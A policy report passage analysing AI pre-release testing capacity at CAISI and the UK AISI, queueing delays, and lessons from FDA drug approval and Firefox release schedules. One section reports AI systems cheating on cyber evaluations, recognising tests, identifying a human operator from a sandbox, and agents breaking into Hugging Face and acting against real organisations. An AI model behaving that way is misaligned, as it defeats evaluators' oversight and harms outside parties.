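| Staff | At most about 43 technical staff (estimated from the budget) | More than 30 technical researchers in May 2024 |
| Evaluations | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 | More than 30 models by December 2025 |

SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) gives the count for CAISI. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written when Beaumont was AISI's director, gives the count for AISI. Both bodies date from 2023, so each has averaged a little over one evaluation a month, about half the 2.5 submissions a month in the example above. The recent pace is probably faster than this average.

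These counts don't measure how many thorough reviews either body could do. A team that must finish before each launch will complete every review on time, even if some are superficial. CAISI also assesses many models that are already on the market, which takes staff time without delaying any release. According to ABC News, CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its safety reports. NIST, its parent agency, still lists new items on Chinese models, including GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Outsiders can therefore see some of CAISI's work on foreign models, but not how many American models are waiting.

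### Why testing takes more work

Many models now get nearly full marks on routine cyber tests, so the tests no longer show which models are more dangerous. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios there was "a crisis in benchmarking". Cisco built its own test because it had no better way to measure its new security models.

Harder tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that customers had asked for a harder version of a popular cyber test, in which models must find and exploit serious flaws that nobody has published. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At the top price, 100 flaws would use up CAISI's whole regular budget. One AI company told Canal that its model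 could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet instead.

IFP assumes in its cost estimate that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, which is hard to reconcile with these accounts. If cyber tests stop being useful in a year or two, CAISI would have to keep paying to replace them, and even $84 million might not be enough.

Models also cheat, and they increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Because a model may get a high score by finding the answer somewhere it shouldn't, evaluators have to read records of its work before they can trust the score. Those records may not help much if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. In April, AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions,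 the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

Tests can cause harm. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during safety testing. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since changed how it secures its evaluations and said more work remains. Better isolation is clearly necessary, but it adds to the work of the same small staff.

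A small increase in the time each review takes can cause long waits. If the average review took 11.5 days instead of 10, capacity would fall from 3 reviews a month to 2.6. With 2.5 submissions a month, the mean wait would eventually rise from 1.67 months to 9.6 months.

### The US-first request

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, saying the model was available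 only to a set of US organisations.

In serial review, the second government starts testing only after the first finishes, so their testing times add up. A queue at the first reviewer makes the delay longer. In the example with capacity for 3 submissions a month, a model spends an average of two months waiting for and undergoing its first review, during which the second reviewer can't start even if its staff are free. The delay could grow, because 10 other countries have set up bodies like AISI. If eleven such bodies each tested a model for two weeks, one after another, the tests would last 22 weeks.

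But Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models, all released in September, were already public when Politico reported the request on 24 September. AISI therefore missed its chance to test them before launch because of the order of testing, but there is no sign that this order delayed their public release. Like a shortage of testers, serial review makes capability jumps larger only if release depends on the last reviewer.

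The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The restriction probably lasted longer in practice, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

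The reversal makes parallel testing possible again. The two governments jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026. But AISI has no legal power to demand access, so another request from Washington could make it test second again.

### Larger submissions and the queue

A developer that expects a long wait has a reason to submit fewer, larger improvements, just as it would if each review had a high fixed cost. Larger improvements take longer to review, so whether the queue grows or shrinks depends on how much longer each review takes compared with the drop in submissions.

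Suppose five developers each improve their models by 2 points a month and submit every two months. The reviewers receive 2.5 submissions a month, each with a 4-point improvement. Each submission takes about ten days to review, and the mean wait is 50 days. Now suppose each developer submits every four months instead, with an 8-point improvement.

| Average time to review 8 points | Share of time reviewers are busy | Mean wait |
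|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 58% | 20 days |
| 20 days | 83% | 100 days |
| 23 days | 96% | 529 days |
| 24 days or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

If the larger review takes 14 days, the developers have relieved the backlog. If it takes 20 days, the reviewers have as much work as before, but the wait doubles because each model waits behind the same number of submissions and each of those takes twice as long. Doubling the size of submissions shortens the wait only if each review takes less than about 18 days, or about 77% longer than before.

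Larger submissions may relieve a review backlog up to a certain size and make it worse beyond that. Small improvements probably fall below that size, because setting up access, running existing tests and writing a report take about as long for a large improvement as for a small one. Review could take much longer when a model has improved so much that existing tests no longer measure its limits, because the reviewers must then build new ones before they can finish. No agency has published review times that would show what that size is.

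Developers can keep the queue itself short by having only one model in it at a time. With five developers, a model then has at most four others ahead of it, and the shortage leads to longer release intervals instead of an endless queue. Suppose the reviewers take the developers in turn, and each submits its newest version when its turn comes. Let *n* be the number of developers, *a* the fixed time for a review, *b* the extra time per point of improvement, and *g* each developer's monthly progress. A review takes *a* + *bgT* if the developer last submitted *T* months ago, and the reviewers must complete *n* of these in *T* months. The shortest interval they can sustain is

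*T* = *na*/(1 − *nbg*)

If a review takes six days plus one day per point of improvement, five developers who each improve by 2 points a month can submit as often as every 1.5 months. If they prefer to submit every two months, each model improves by 4 points. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the shortest possible interval rises to three months, and each developer's jump rises to 12 points. Without the limit on reviewers, the developers would have kept submitting every two months, with jumps of 8 points. At 6 points a month, no interval is long enough, because testing the improvements would take up all the reviewers' time and leave none for the six fixed days of each review.

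There is no sign of this cycle so far. Developers have mostly released models without waiting for outside reviewers to finish, and Google was still releasing models more often in November. The cycle would most likely start if a law required a completed review before release without adding reviewers.

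## What does drug approval lag show?

Governments have reviewed new drugs for much longer than anyone has tested AI models, so there are decades of evidence on how delays, backlogs and deadlines in drug approval affect the flow of new products. In the United States, a company tests a drug on patients in clinical trials, usually for several years, then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a new drug application. The FDA either approves the drug or sends back a list of problems, which the company can address in another round of review.

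Congress created this system in 1938, after an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. At first a company only had to show that its drug was safe, according to FDA's *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present*. If FDA didn't respond within two months, the company could in theory start selling the drug. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove, with well-controlled trials, that their drugs worked. Applications grew to perhaps hundreds of volumes.

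### Fewer drugs, or later ones?

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential estimate of how much the 1962 law had reduced the number of new drugs. He projected the earlier rate of introductions forward and attributed the shortfall to the law. By his count, companies introduced 42 drugs a year with a new active ingredient in 1951–62, and only 16 a year in 1963–70. The FDA's yearly records show a much smaller fall.

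| Average per year | 1951–62 | 1963–70 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ingredients, Peltzman | 42 | 16 | −61% |
| Other new drugs, Peltzman | 298 | 94 | −68% |
| New ingredients, FDA | 19 | 13 | −30% |
| Other new drugs, FDA | 243 | 59 | −76% |

Both lists are supposed to cover ingredients that nobody had sold before, so it is unclear why they differ so much. The law also can't explain the whole decline in other new drugs, because FDA approvals of them had already fallen by more than half between 1956 and 1961. Approvals of new ingredients had not started to fall by 1961, which fits Peltzman's explanation better. But companies may also have become more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects and prompted Congress to pass the law.

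It is better to compare the United States with a country that had looser rules than with its own past. Wardell (1973), in *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain*, found that from 1962 to 1971 nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Critics of the FDA called this difference the "drug lag".

Counting drugs this way gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough. Alexander Schmidt, then the FDA's commissioner, conceded the lag existed but denied that it had hurt American patients, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*. He said Americans had not missed any significant breakthroughs made in other countries. British patients also suffered more harmful side effects from new drugs, as one would expect with more of them on sale.

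An update for 1977 to 1987, also called *The drug lag*, put the average US lag behind Britain at 1.9 years in both 1978–82 and 1983–87. A constant delay has the same effect in the staircase model. The two countries also differed in which drugs were available at all, with 70 available only in Britain and 54 only in the United States.

The lag also varied by type of drug, from 0.8 years for infections to 5.1 years for lung disease. Uneven delays matter less for drugs than for AI models, because a late asthma treatment is still useful after a newer antibiotic has come out.

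### What user fees did to waiting times

By the early 1990s Congress was worried about a "sizeable backlog" of applications at FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. Congress passed that Act in 1992. Under it, drug companies pay for part of the review and FDA commits to target dates. By 1997 FDA was supposed to finish its first review of 90% of standard applications within 12 months, a target it later tightened to 10 months. The target was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant advance over existing treatments.

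FDA used the money mainly to hire people. Its drug review staff grew by about 77% between 1993 and 2001, from 1,300 to 2,300, according to *Food And Drug Administration* (2002), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Over the same period, the median approval time fell from 27 months to 14 for standard drugs and from 21 to 6 for priority drugs. The number of new applications hardly changed, so this is about as close as real data come to showing how extra reviewers affect waiting times.

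Approval times were already falling by 1.7% a year before the Act. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts...* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) uses data on 662 approvals to separate the Act's effect from that trend, adjusting for the type of disease, priority status and other differences between drugs. It estimates that without the Act, approval times would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. The actual figure for 2002 was 14.2, so the Act accounts for about six months of the ten-month reduction. Most of the gain came before 1997. The estimate assumes that the old trend would have continued, which nobody can check.

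FDA can meet its target date for a review without approving the drug. It can send the company a list of problems instead, and the drug then needs another round of review. Among the standard drugs that FDA approved, the share that got through in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001. For standard drugs with a new active ingredient, the median approval time rose again, from about 13 months in 1998 to 20 in 2001. GAO found that both FDA and the industry blamed the targets for some of the extra rounds. If Congress gave AI testers a firm deadline but let them ask for repairs, the testers could meet it every time while models still came out late.

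The faster reviews left FDA with fewer resources for its other work. To keep collecting the fees, FDA had to maintain its spending on drug review, and it also had to cover pay rises out of existing funds. Its staff for everything else, including food safety and medical devices, shrank from 7,736 in 1992 to 6,571 in 2000. Drug reviewers had less time for training, and FDA lost scientific staff faster than other federal health agencies did.

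FDA still mostly keeps to its targets. Preliminary figures for the 2023 fiscal year show that it met 9 of its 10 review goals.

### The 1996 peak

If clearing a backlog releases products in bursts, drug approvals should have jumped while waiting times were falling. They did in 1996, when the FDA approved 53 new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States), up from 28 the year before.

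| Year | New molecular entities approved | All applications received | Median months to approve a standard drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 25 | 99 | 27 |
| 1994 | 22 | 114 | 23 |
| 1995 | 28 | 121 | 18 |
| 1996 | 53 | 120 | 17 |
| 1997 | 39 | 128 | 15 |
| 1998 | 30 | 121 | 13 |
| 1999 | 35 | 139 | 14 |
| 2000 | 27 | 115 | 13 |
| 2001 | 24 | 98 | 14 |

When waits get shorter, drugs that waited the old, long time come out alongside drugs that waited the new, short time. This creates a one-off surplus equal to the monthly flow of drugs multiplied by the number of months cut from the wait. In 1987–92, FDA approved an average of 24 new molecular entities a year, or two a month. The median wait fell by 14 months between 1993 and 1998, so shorter waits should have added about 28 approvals. FDA approved 197 in those six years, 53 more than at the old rate, so the backlog would explain about half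 of the increase.

The total is plausible, but the timing doesn't fit. Waits had already fallen by nine of the 14 months by 1995, which should have produced 18 extra approvals by then, but there were only three. From 1996 to 1998, shorter waits should have added 10, but there were 50.

The drugs approved in 1996 did not come mostly from the backlog either. Half of the new molecular entities had taken 14.3 months or less, according to FDA (1997), so companies had submitted them well after the Act took effect. FDA approved one of them, the HIV drug Crixivan, in 1.4 months. The median for all standard drugs is a rough proxy for how long each new molecular entity waited, but it would have to be very wrong for the backlog to be the main cause.

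FDA also approved a larger share of the applications it received. In its *Performance Report* (1996), FDA put the share at roughly 56% just before the Act and expected it to approach 80% for applications from the 1995 fiscal year. FDA attributed the increase to better applications. It refused to accept 34 incomplete applications in 1993 and only 9 from 1995. If the higher rate applied equally to new molecular entities, it would raise approvals from 24 a year to 34, or about 30 more over three years. Together with the shorter waits, that would explain about 40 of the 50 extra approvals in 1996–98.

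But a higher approval rate should have lasted, and in 2001–03 the FDA approved only 21 new molecular entities a year. Companies may have had an unusual number of good drugs ready in the mid-1990s. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2006) is similarly cautious. It mentions analysts who attribute part of the peak to the Act, provided there was a backlog to clear.

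The peak supports the idea that clearing a queue releases products in a burst, but on these figures the queue produced between a fifth and a half of the peak. The burst increased the number of drugs, but each drug was no larger an advance than it would have been a year later. Patients could use all 53 drugs, while if a developer had five AI models in a queue and all five cleared at once, most customers would use only the best one, and the public frontier would rise in a single step. The drug data can therefore show whether releases bunch, but not whether bunching makes the jumps larger.

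The 1996 peak also misled people afterwards. Approvals fell for years, and *Is the Pharmaceutical Industry in a Productivity Crisis?* (Cockburn, 2007) addressed the resulting alarm. *The Blockbuster Bubble* (McCaughan) later called 1996 and 1997 outliers from the historic rate. Approvals show no clear decline over the decade after 1994, when FDA approved 22 new molecular entities.

### Approvals bunch before deadlines

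Target dates also produce bunching, even when there is no backlog. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that FDA approvals after 1992 piled up just before the target dates. Drugs approved in those periods later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings. The researchers suspect that FDA staff ran out of time to settle the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks, which are the last steps of a review.

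The dispute over this finding began with an earlier article by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, published in March 2008. It reported serious safety problems in 14% of the drugs that FDA approved near a deadline and 3% of the others. FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said FDA's own records had missed many more, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. The corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11). With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how researchers classify each one.

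Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, criticized the 2012 study on similar grounds. After correcting errors and adding variables they thought the study should have included, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 article, so he was defending his own agency, though that doesn't make his corrections wrong. The bunching is easier to see than the link between deadlines and harm, which is plausible but far from settled.

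Drug reviewers bunch their decisions even when no formal deadline requires it. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) combined approvals from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of them, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Legal time limits differ between countries and are not tied to the calendar year, so Cohen, Gurun and Li think officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates. The December surge was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs in earlier months.

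Drugs from these rushes also had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the size of the market and priority status, and found that the December drugs were no more novel than others, which makes it less likely that regulators had just left their hardest cases until last. For some American drugs they also had submission dates, and they found no sign that companies timed their applications to reach a lenient December review. They estimate that rushing causes between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they can't see how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so the net effect could even be positive.

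This kind of bunching could enlarge public capability jumps if release depended on the reviewers' decision, because several developers might hear back in the last week of the year. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring regulators to spread approvals over time, or holding some drugs from a busy period for a second review.

### Did faster review do more good than harm?

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, compared the benefits and harms of earlier access to drugs under the 1992 Act and its 1997 renewal. Using drug sales, review times and withdrawals, they estimated that patients and companies had gained between $14 billion and $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they assumed that the Act was to blame for every drug FDA approved under it that later left the market for safety reasons, and that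 nobody had benefited from those drugs. Even with these assumptions, they found at most 56,000 lost years of life.

That ceiling is probably much too low, because it relies on side effects reported to FDA, and most go unreported. For the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, the count from such reports was 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues, who studied patients in California, estimated in 2005 that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks, 44% of them fatal. That implies at least 38,720 deaths. If each death meant 16.2 lost years of life, as Philipson and colleagues assume, Vioxx alone caused the loss of about 627,000 years of life, twice their highest estimate of the Act's benefits.

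An FDA official dismissed Graham's figures as the output of a model with many assumptions. FDA might also have approved Vioxx even after a longer review. But a result that one drug can reverse is weak evidence about whether fast review is generally worth the risk. AI review may have the same problem if most releases are harmless and a rare bad one causes most of the damage.

Simple withdrawal rates don't establish whether the Act led to more unsafe drugs being approved. GAO found that 1.56% of the drugs FDA approved in 1993–96 later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5.34% of those approved in 1997–2000. But the rate rose only from 3.10% for drugs approved in the eight years before the Act to 3.47% for those approved in the eight years after it. FDA objected that each four-year period had too few withdrawals to support a comparison, and the eight-year figures suggest that this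 objection was reasonable.

### Does costly review favour larger improvements?

If each review has a high fixed cost, a developer should prefer to submit fewer, larger improvements. The 1962 law greatly raised the cost of an application, so this effect should appear after it if it appears anywhere. New active ingredients can stand in for large improvements, and new combinations or versions of old ingredients for small ones.

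The answer depends on whose figures one uses. In Peltzman's figures, new ingredients made up 12% of new drugs before the law and 15% after it, a small change. In FDA's figures, their share rose from 7% to 18%, but most of that rise came before Congress changed the law, since the share had already reached 15% in 1961. The requirement to prove effectiveness may also have eliminated many minor products because they didn't work, regardless of what an application cost.

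Later evidence, if it shows anything, suggests the opposite. In 2006 GAO reported that applications for all new drugs had grown by 38% between 1993 and 2004, while applications for new molecular entities had grown by only 7%. Companies therefore submitted proportionally more minor products while fees were rising. However, fees are a small part of the cost of a drug, and faster review made every application more attractive.

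Drug companies also have little reason to batch many of their small changes, even if a full application costs a lot, because FDA has cheaper routes for such changes. A company can file a supplement to its original application to add a new use for a drug or change how a factory makes it. In the 2001 fiscal year, FDA handled 101 new applications, 168 supplements for new uses or doses, and 2,069 for manufacturing changes. It aimed to review most manufacturing supplements within four months.

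All this evidence is weak because none of these studies measured how much better each new drug was than the last, which a test of the theory would require.

### How far does the comparison hold?

A company submits one molecule for approval, and if the FDA takes three years to review it, patients get that same molecule three years later. Any successor needs its own trials and application. Drug approval therefore has no good equivalent of an AI developer replacing a model under review with a better one.

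A drug company also can't use an unapproved asthma treatment to invent its next product, the way an AI developer can use an unreleased model. The drug company earns nothing from the treatment until it is approved, and the patent is running out in the meantime, so the company has more reason than an AI developer to press for a quick decision.

The timescales differ as well. The new molecular entities of 1996 had a median development time of just under nine years from the first application to test them on people, and a 14-month review took up roughly an eighth of that. Leading AI models keep their lead for a median of about seven weeks, so a 30-day review lasts more than half as long as the typical lead. Drug regulators can make errors of several months without changing which products companies choose to develop, but errors that long in AI review might change those choices.

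The findings about how drug reviewers behave carry over best to AI review, because they don't depend on the product. Extra staff shortened the queue, officials decided just before their deadlines, and a target for answering applications turned out to be different from a target for approving them.

### AI-enabled medical devices

Software that reads medical scans resembles an AI model more closely than a drug does. Its maker can retrain it on new scans while the FDA reviews an earlier, frozen version, and each new version replaces the last. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, the maker of a device already on sale must make a new submission for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, which gives the maker a reason to save up improvements and submit them together.

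Congress gave FDA a way around this in December 2022. A maker can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, describing changes it expects to make later. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without another submission. FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three things:

- a description of each planned change, specific enough for FDA to check
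- a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will get the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks

The device has to keep its intended use, and the maker still needs a new submission for a significant change outside the plan.

Suppose that every month a company retrains a program that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to add training scans from new hospitals, provided that each version finds at least as many strokes as the last on a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. Hospitals could then get twelve small updates a year. Without the plan, the company might save the same improvements for one or two submissions. In the cost formula, the company pays most of *K* once for a whole series of updates. The rule is still new, and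 there is little published evidence on whether makers with plans release smaller updates more often.

A frontier model fits this scheme less well, because its developer often can't say in advance what a change will do. Retraining a stroke detector won't give it unrelated dangerous skills, but a newly pretrained general model may gain some that its developer did not plan and that the agreed tests don't cover. A plan could more easily cover modest post-training updates to a model that testers have already examined, with a full review for each new pretraining run. Even then, the pass marks would have to be set carefully, because a model that recognises the tests could pass them without being safe.

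## What do software release trains show?

Software companies also must decide how long to test a product and how often to release it. Many use a release train, a schedule of fixed release dates in which any change that is not ready waits for the next date. The best-studied example is the Firefox web browser, because Mozilla switched it from roughly yearly releases to a train in 2011 and keeps public records of its bugs and tests.

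Each version of a browser includes everything in the version before it, so a user who skips one version gets two sets of changes at once. In this respect, browsers are more like AI models than drugs are.

### Testing time and release interval

Mozilla now releases a new version of Firefox every two weeks. According to the timetable in Mozilla's *Firefox 160*, developers could add changes to that version from 11 October 2026. On 22 October Mozilla cut off new work and began beta testing, in which volunteers use the new version and developers fix the problems they find. The last beta was due on 4 November, the final candidate on 5 November and the public release on 10 November, at first for a quarter of users. A feature that missed the cut-off had to wait for version 161, due two weeks after version 160.

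Version 160 spent 19 days in testing, although releases are only 14 days apart, because the stages of different versions overlap. According to Mozilla's release calendar, version 161 was due to reach the public on 24 November, while version 162 was in beta and developers were still adding features to version 163.

Google recently cut the interval between releases of its Chrome browser from 28 days to 14. The testing time, from cut-off to release, fell only from 29 days to 22 (Mason and Ravichandran, 2026, *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle*), so the testing of successive versions now overlaps more. Google cut off version 154 eight days before releasing version 153, whereas under the old schedule it would have done so only one day before. Mason and Ravichandran (2026) confirm in *Fresher features, faster fixes* that version 154 was already in beta when version 153 came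 out on 8 September.

When software was released more often, each release was smaller because the total number of features did not rise. When Google moved Chrome from six-week to four-week releases in 2021, it told developers that it would not ship more features as a result. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) makes the same point about the two-week cycle.

Mozilla's plans for this winter separate the size of a release from the wait for it.

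| Firefox version | Cut-off | Days since last cut-off | Days from cut-off to release | Release | Days since last release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 3 Dec | 14 | 40 | 12 Jan | 35 |
| 164 | 7 Jan | 35 | 19 | 26 Jan | 14 |
| 165 | 21 Jan | 14 | 19 | 9 Feb | 14 |

Users will wait five weeks for version 163, which will contain two weeks of new work. Version 164 will follow two weeks later with five weeks of new work, though developers may do less over the holidays. As in the staircase, the size of a release depends on the time between cut-offs, so the extra testing time for version 163 delays it without making it larger.

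### Exceptions to the schedule

Trains have exceptions for urgent changes. Mozilla can add a fix to a version that is already in beta (an "uplift") or put out an extra "dot release" between scheduled versions. An uplifted change gets less testing than the rest of the version. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) warns that urgent patches can introduce new faults and upset the balance between new work and quality.

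Pressure for exceptions seems to grow when scheduled releases are far apart. Mozilla announced weekly slots for dot releases because the four-week schedule could still leave fixes and features waiting longer than necessary (Meehan, 2026, *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*). Version 152 had as many as six dot releases. Mozilla then moved to a two-week cycle in September, which Linuxiac's *Firefox to Test a Two-Week Release Cycle Starting in September* describes as an experiment.

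Unclear cut-offs can also hold work back. This year Mozilla abolished its "soft freeze", a time at the end of each development period when it discouraged risky changes. According to *Nightly soft freeze discontinuation and updated Beta schedule starting with Firefox 149* (VanderMeulen, 2026), developers treated the freeze more strictly than Mozilla intended and hesitated because they weren't sure when it began or ended. AI developers who don't know what a review requires might also hesitate.

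### Bugs and crashes after the 2011 switch

Before 2011, major versions of Firefox came out about a year apart, with minor versions in between that contained mostly fixes. From version 5 onwards, Mozilla released a major version every six weeks. But *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* (Khomh, Adams and colleagues, 2015) explains that each version spent six weeks in each of three stages, so it took at least 18 weeks to reach the public. If a feature needed more work, developers switched it off and left it for the next version.

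*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, by Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, compared 7 major, 29 minor and 50 test versions of Firefox from 2010 and 2011, before and after its switch to faster releases. It found no significant difference in crashes per day or in the crash-related bugs that users reported per day. With so few versions, the study could have missed a modest difference.

Firefox versions released after Mozilla changed its release schedule crashed sooner after startup than earlier versions. The median time to a crash was about 11 minutes for the typical version before the change and about 6 minutes for the typical version after it. However, a Mozilla engineer told Khomh and colleagues that the decline began around Firefox 4, the last version on the old schedule, and probably came from other changes Mozilla made at the time.

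Developers fixed bugs faster after the switch, in a median of 6 days instead of 16, but they fixed a smaller share of them. Almost all the older versions had fixes for at least half of the bugs users reported after release, but none of the newer ones did. Another engineer attributed this to developers pushing the hard bugs into later versions. That may also partly explain the shorter median, which covers only fixed bugs.

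The engineers also said developers had less reason to cram unfinished features into a release when the next one was only weeks away. An AI developer might likewise accept a reviewer's request for repairs more readily if it could release the repaired model one month later rather than six.

### Who took the updates?

Users adopted the smaller updates sooner. Khomh and colleagues estimated each version's share of users from its share of crash reports, which works only if the versions crash about equally often. Firefox 4 took nine weeks after its release to account for half of all crash reports, and Firefox 7 took four. Automatic updates have since made adoption speed less relevant, and the 2015 study dropped it.

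Almost 20% of Firefox users stayed on an old version for a long time. Many were companies, which complained that they couldn't check their own systems against a new version every six weeks. Mozilla responded with a slower version for organisations. *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (2019) describes Mozilla's plan for a major release of that version about every 12 months. Chrome has a similar channel with an eight-week cycle, whose users get about four ordinary releases' worth of new features at once. These organisations chose larger jumps because even a small update took work to prepare for.

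Frequent releases create work for support staff too. Support questions rise by about 30% in the first ten days after a typical Firefox release. That leaves 18 quieter days before the next release on a four-week schedule, and four on a two-week schedule. Mozilla expects these increases to come more often and warns that its volunteers could burn out.

### More versions, narrower tests

A release train can stay on schedule even when testers have too little time, if they agree to test less. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, examined 312,502 runs of 1,547 tests from 2006 to 2012, covering five major versions before the switch to rapid releases and nine after it. Most were manual tests, in which a person followed written steps, such as opening two web pages and checking that the back button worked.

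| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Different tests run on one major version | Almost 1,100 (Firefox 4) | 270 (Firefox 5), falling to 100 (Firefox 12) |
| People who ran tests, all versions together | 6,010 | 105 |
| Test runs per tester per day (median) | 35 | 120 |

A much smaller group of testers was repeating a much shorter list of tests. Some of this would happen with any short release, so Mäntylä and colleagues adjusted for release length and the project's development over time. After this, the rise in test runs per day was no longer significant, but the new release model was still associated with fewer different tests and fewer testers.

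A Mozilla test engineer confirmed that the team had narrowed its testing to the areas most likely to fail, and considered this a strength because testers could examine those areas in depth. But Mozilla had lost much of its large and varied group of volunteers, and often didn't hear about problems until after release.

These figures probably exaggerate the loss. Mozilla automated many of its tests around the time of the switch, and the records cover few automated tests. The count of 6,010 testers also covers several years of releases, while the count of 105 covers little more than one year.

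The engineer said "the deadlines ran in serial, now they run in parallel", which is almost how this report describes serial and parallel review. The team always had three unreleased versions to manage, and it gave most of its attention to the one closest to release. Reviewers assessing several AI models at once with the same staff would probably do the same. The interval between releases would stay short, but the later models might get little attention until just before their release dates.

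### Why finished fixes waited longer

Mozilla's developers expected the train to bring fixes to users sooner. *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 72,114 bug reports and improvement requests, about half from each period. It measured the time from the day a developer finished a change to the day Mozilla released it. Under the train, finished changes waited a median of 57 days (54%) longer. An earlier version of the analysis, *The impact of switching to a rapid release cycle*, found a difference of 50 days.

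The design of the train explains a good part of this. A change finished during a version's first six-week stage still had to go through the two later stages, so it waited 12 to 18 weeks unless Mozilla moved it ahead. Under the old system, Mozilla could often put a finished fix into the next minor version. It released 104 minor and 7 major versions in the older period, and 50 minor and 23 major versions in the newer one. Counting both kinds, the median time between releases was 40 days before the switch and 42 days after it.

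The total time from the first report of a problem to the release of its fix did not change significantly. Developers finished fixes sooner, but the fixes then waited longer to be released. The waits became more consistent, so users could better predict when a fix would arrive.

The finding is limited because it concerns one project, and because da Costa and colleagues could match 97% of the recorded code changes to reports in the newer period but only 77% in the older one. They also asked developers for their views, and of the 14 who commented on this result, six agreed with it and five disagreed. One who agreed said that developers no longer rushed features into a release, because missing one wasn't a big deal.

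Firefox's major releases became smaller and more frequent while finished changes waited longer to be released. An AI developer could in principle do the same by reviewing each model for longer and releasing models more often.

### Does outside approval make software safer?

Mozilla tests its own browser and decides when to release it. The usual source of evidence on outside approval is a series of surveys by DORA, a research group that studies how organisations deliver software. *Accelerate* (2018), by DORA's founders Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, draws on more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Organisations that required a manager or a change advisory board (a committee outside the team) to approve each change released changes less often, took longer to deliver them and recovered more slowly from failures. Their changes were no less likely to fail.

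The surveys also found that organisations that released more often had fewer failures per change. The best performers released 46 times as often as the worst, and their changes were about a fifth as likely to fail. This fits the idea that small changes are easier to check and repair.

Neither result shows what causes what. A company may set up an approval board because it has had a serious failure. A bank with forty-year-old computer systems may need more approvals and more time for each change than a new company that runs a website. Skill may also explain why some teams release often and make few mistakes, so a less skilled team that copied their schedule might break things more often.

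The answers also come from people rating their own organisations, and people who like where they work may rate it highly on everything. In the Firefox research, da Costa and colleagues surveyed 37 developers, who most often said the reason for adopting rapid releases was to deliver fixes faster, but Firefox's own records did not show that fixes arrived faster. Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed the research on rapid releases and found that much of it relied on opinions instead of measurements.

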